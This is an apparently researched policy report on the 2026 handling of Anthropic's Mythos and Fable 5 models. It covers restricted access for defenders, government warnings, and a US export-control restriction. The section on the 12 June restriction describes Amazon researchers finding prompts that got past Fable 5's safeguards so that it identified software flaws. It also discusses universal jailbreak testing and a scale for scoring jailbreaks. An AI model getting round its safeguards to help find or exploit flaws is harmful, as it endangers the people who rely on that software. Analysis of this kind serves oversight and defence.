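| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 5 June | Trump signs a national security memorandum on AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Senator Mark Warner describes an NSA test of Mythos |
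| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 3 August | The administration finishes its private review framework |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic had the best evidence about the model. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases in which developers had already fixed the flaws. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The second was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third,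 the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

For many of the flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code doesn't help an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can verify the earlier claim by checking that the description matches the code.

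Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to everyone because it thought its safeguards were not yet good enough. Keeping the model to itself would have left defenders no better prepared when another company caught up. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

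The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), that the restriction sounded necessary to him. UK AISI's tests soon gave independent support to Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skills. The arrangement's main weakness was that a private company decided whom to protect first. None of the launch partners was a hospital or a water company. Hospitals and water companies would benefit only after their suppliers fixed a flaw and they installed the update.

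### British ministers write to business

The British government responded eight days after Anthropic's announcement with an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026), from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. Their main evidence was UK AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model it had assessed before. The ministers also pointed out that OpenAI was expanding its own programme of restricted access for defenders, so the change was not confined to one company.

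The ministers wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Taken literally, this would be an eightfold increase in a year instead of a nearly threefold one. They did not explain what was doubling. UK AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months was an estimate for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, which does not measure how much damage they can do.

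In the letter, the ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and rehearse their response to an attack. They also asked them to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, and to join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks on them. The ministers acknowledged that they would recommend the same steps against ordinary attacks.

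The head of the NCSC followed with a similar appeal in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services to say that Ofcom would check on their progress. By late May the technology department, DSIT (2026), was publicising £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience and inviting companies to sign a pledge.

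The letter was a quick warning based on an independent test, and it gave its reasons publicly. Companies could follow its advice, which was worth following even if the threat proved smaller than expected. But the letter imposed no duties, and it could do little for a utility whose main problem was old equipment that couldn't be updated.

### What Washington knew, and the two June documents

American officials had at least as much information. Anthropic was already discussing the model's capabilities with them when it announced Project Glasswing. The NSA had access in the spring, used the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks and tested it on Microsoft software, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials who gave that account said the agency was impressed by the model's speed but did not disclose which flaws it had found.

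The US government took longer than the UK government to act publicly, partly because it was designing a new system rather than repeating existing advice. Trump called off one signing of the executive order before signing it on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up voluntary reviews of the most capable models. Officials first needed the review system a week after the signing, when Anthropic released Fable 5, but it did not yet exist.

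The White House memorandum of 5 June dealt instead with how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Trump instructed them to quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers, and to ensure that no supplier could disable a system they depended on or alter it without approval. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies, but allowed waivers of up to a year where security required them.

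Parts of the White House text do concern early warning. The intelligence director must prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and agencies had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. But the public text has no procedure for when someone gets around the safeguards of a model already on sale, which happened within a week.

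### Senator Warner's account of an NSA test

On 11 June Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems in hours rather than weeks. Warner, who was arguing for compulsory testing before release, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's claim.

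An anonymous US official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said the model had found some flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, during joint testing by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* points out that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time.

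Social media users turned Warner's remark into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist whose article had spread the quotation, then wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out such caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. This view was his judgement, not first-hand knowledge of the test.

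The official's version is safer to rely on. It supports Warner's general point that the model alarmed people who had tested it on real systems, but both accounts probably describe the same exercise, so it should not count as a separate finding. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* identifies the model as Mythos Preview, which fits the dates, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. Nobody has said publicly how many systems the agencies tested, what access the model started with or whether security staff were trying to stop it.

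### The restriction of 12 June

Different evidence led to the restriction. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the restriction to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (Nairametrics, 2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says Jassy had raised the problem with senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had a reason to exaggerate the problem, because it develops competing models, but also a reason not to, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

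White House officials met to discuss the claim, and security researchers began testing it. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Accounts of the reply conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to do either, as quoted in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the episode as a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the government's letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, contained no details. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may well refuse to withdraw a product over a flaw it considers trivial.

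Officials chose a third option, which was to use export controls to bar every foreign national from both models. Trump approved this although some in the White House worried it would hinder innovation. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone three days after releasing them.

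### Was the restriction proportionate?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the company's evidence that it was not. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model the company tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

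If those results are right, the restriction prevented almost no harm, because a foreign hacker who lost Fable 5 could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7. Under the rule for comparing costs with losses, the expected benefit would then be small however serious a cyber attack might be, because the restriction would prevent almost none of the loss.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but there was some outside support for it. More than 100 security specialists, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Nvidia was a Glasswing partner, so not all the signatories were disinterested. The government has not published the results of its own tests of Amazon's claim.

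Officials could have had a better reason than the reported flaws. If Amazon had found one way around the safeguards within days, other people might soon find a worse one. Before the launch, American and British government testers and others had spent thousands of hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks many kinds of harmful help, without finding one. But Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. So a pause of a few days while testers checked for a more serious problem might have been reasonable.

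The order was badly designed for that purpose. Amazon's method bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but that was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from trusted defenders, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. The rule also sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British security researcher could not. Straight Arrow reports that UK AISI, which had helped test the safeguards, also lost access. It was still cut off on 22 June, when the Five Eyes agencies issued their joint warning about AI and cyber attacks.

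Some American companies in Project Glasswing kept the older Mythos Preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Defenders lost the newer model, but keeping the older one reduced the harm to them.

The legal basis is also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one as broad as this. Because the government did not publish its reasons, some people suspected that it was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February,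 and the two had argued over military uses of its models.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the case for the restriction looks even weaker.

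Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to commitments like these. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the decision to lift the controls was due to Anthropic having fixed the problem and how much to the company's wider promises.

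One useful result was a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. Anthropic has not published enough about the method for outsiders to score it on the others. If there had been an agreed scale in June, officials and the company could at least have argued about particular scores. The companies that wrote the scale would still have an interest in low scores, so a government would need its own testers to check them.

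With OpenAI's GPT-5.6, officials instead asked the company to limit the first release to vetted partners, as *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 1 July. The restricted period lasted about two weeks. Limiting the release was much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already relied on, and it let some defenders use GPT-5.6 in the meantime. The process was hardly more open, because the government published neither the evidence for its request nor, in August, its new review framework.

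### What the head start achieved

Project Glasswing provides the best evidence of practical results. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. By early June, the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

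The limited release therefore gave defenders time, and at least some of them used it well. They had nine weeks between the announcement and the launch of Fable 5, and some launch partners had started several weeks earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the public launch with Anthropic's view in April that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The defenders' head start over attackers is harder to measure. It was shorter than nine weeks if attackers could misuse GPT-5.5, which performed about as well in UK AISI's tests, but longer if the safeguards on both companies' models held.

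The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws the partners found, not the number they fixed. IAPS warned before the June order that limited access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies share information quickly enough for people to patch their systems. CISA, which would normally pass such information to American utilities, was short of staff. Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while, because they can study the update to find the flaw, as GLM 5.3 later did with Firefox.

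Nobody has shown that Project Glasswing prevented a particular attack. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September used known weaknesses. Against these, the ministers' advice in April was probably more useful than a search for unknown ones. Attackers may have used known weaknesses because they never needed Mythos-level skills, or because defenders had already fixed the flaws that such skills would have exposed.

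Anthropic has made restricted access a lasting arrangement. In October it launched a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### Improvised, and still largely secret

Hersman fairly compares the June dispute to a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up the rules as they played. Amazon, a commercial partner, brought its finding to the cabinet through its chief executive. Within days, officials had used a law written for exports to shut down a product worldwide, ten days after the president had signed an order for voluntary reviews. A clearinghouse like the one Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed in 2024 could have sent Amazon's report to CAISI, which could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone decided on a restriction. Anthropic's position was compatible with such a process, since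 it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

The public still cannot read the directive of 12 June or the memorandum's classified annex, and the NSA has not released the results of its tests. The agency may have good reasons to keep secret which flaws it found in its own networks and whether it has used Mythos to attack other networks. The Commerce Department seems to have a much weaker case for withholding its reasons for restricting Fable 5, because Anthropic has publicly described the bypass and blocked it.
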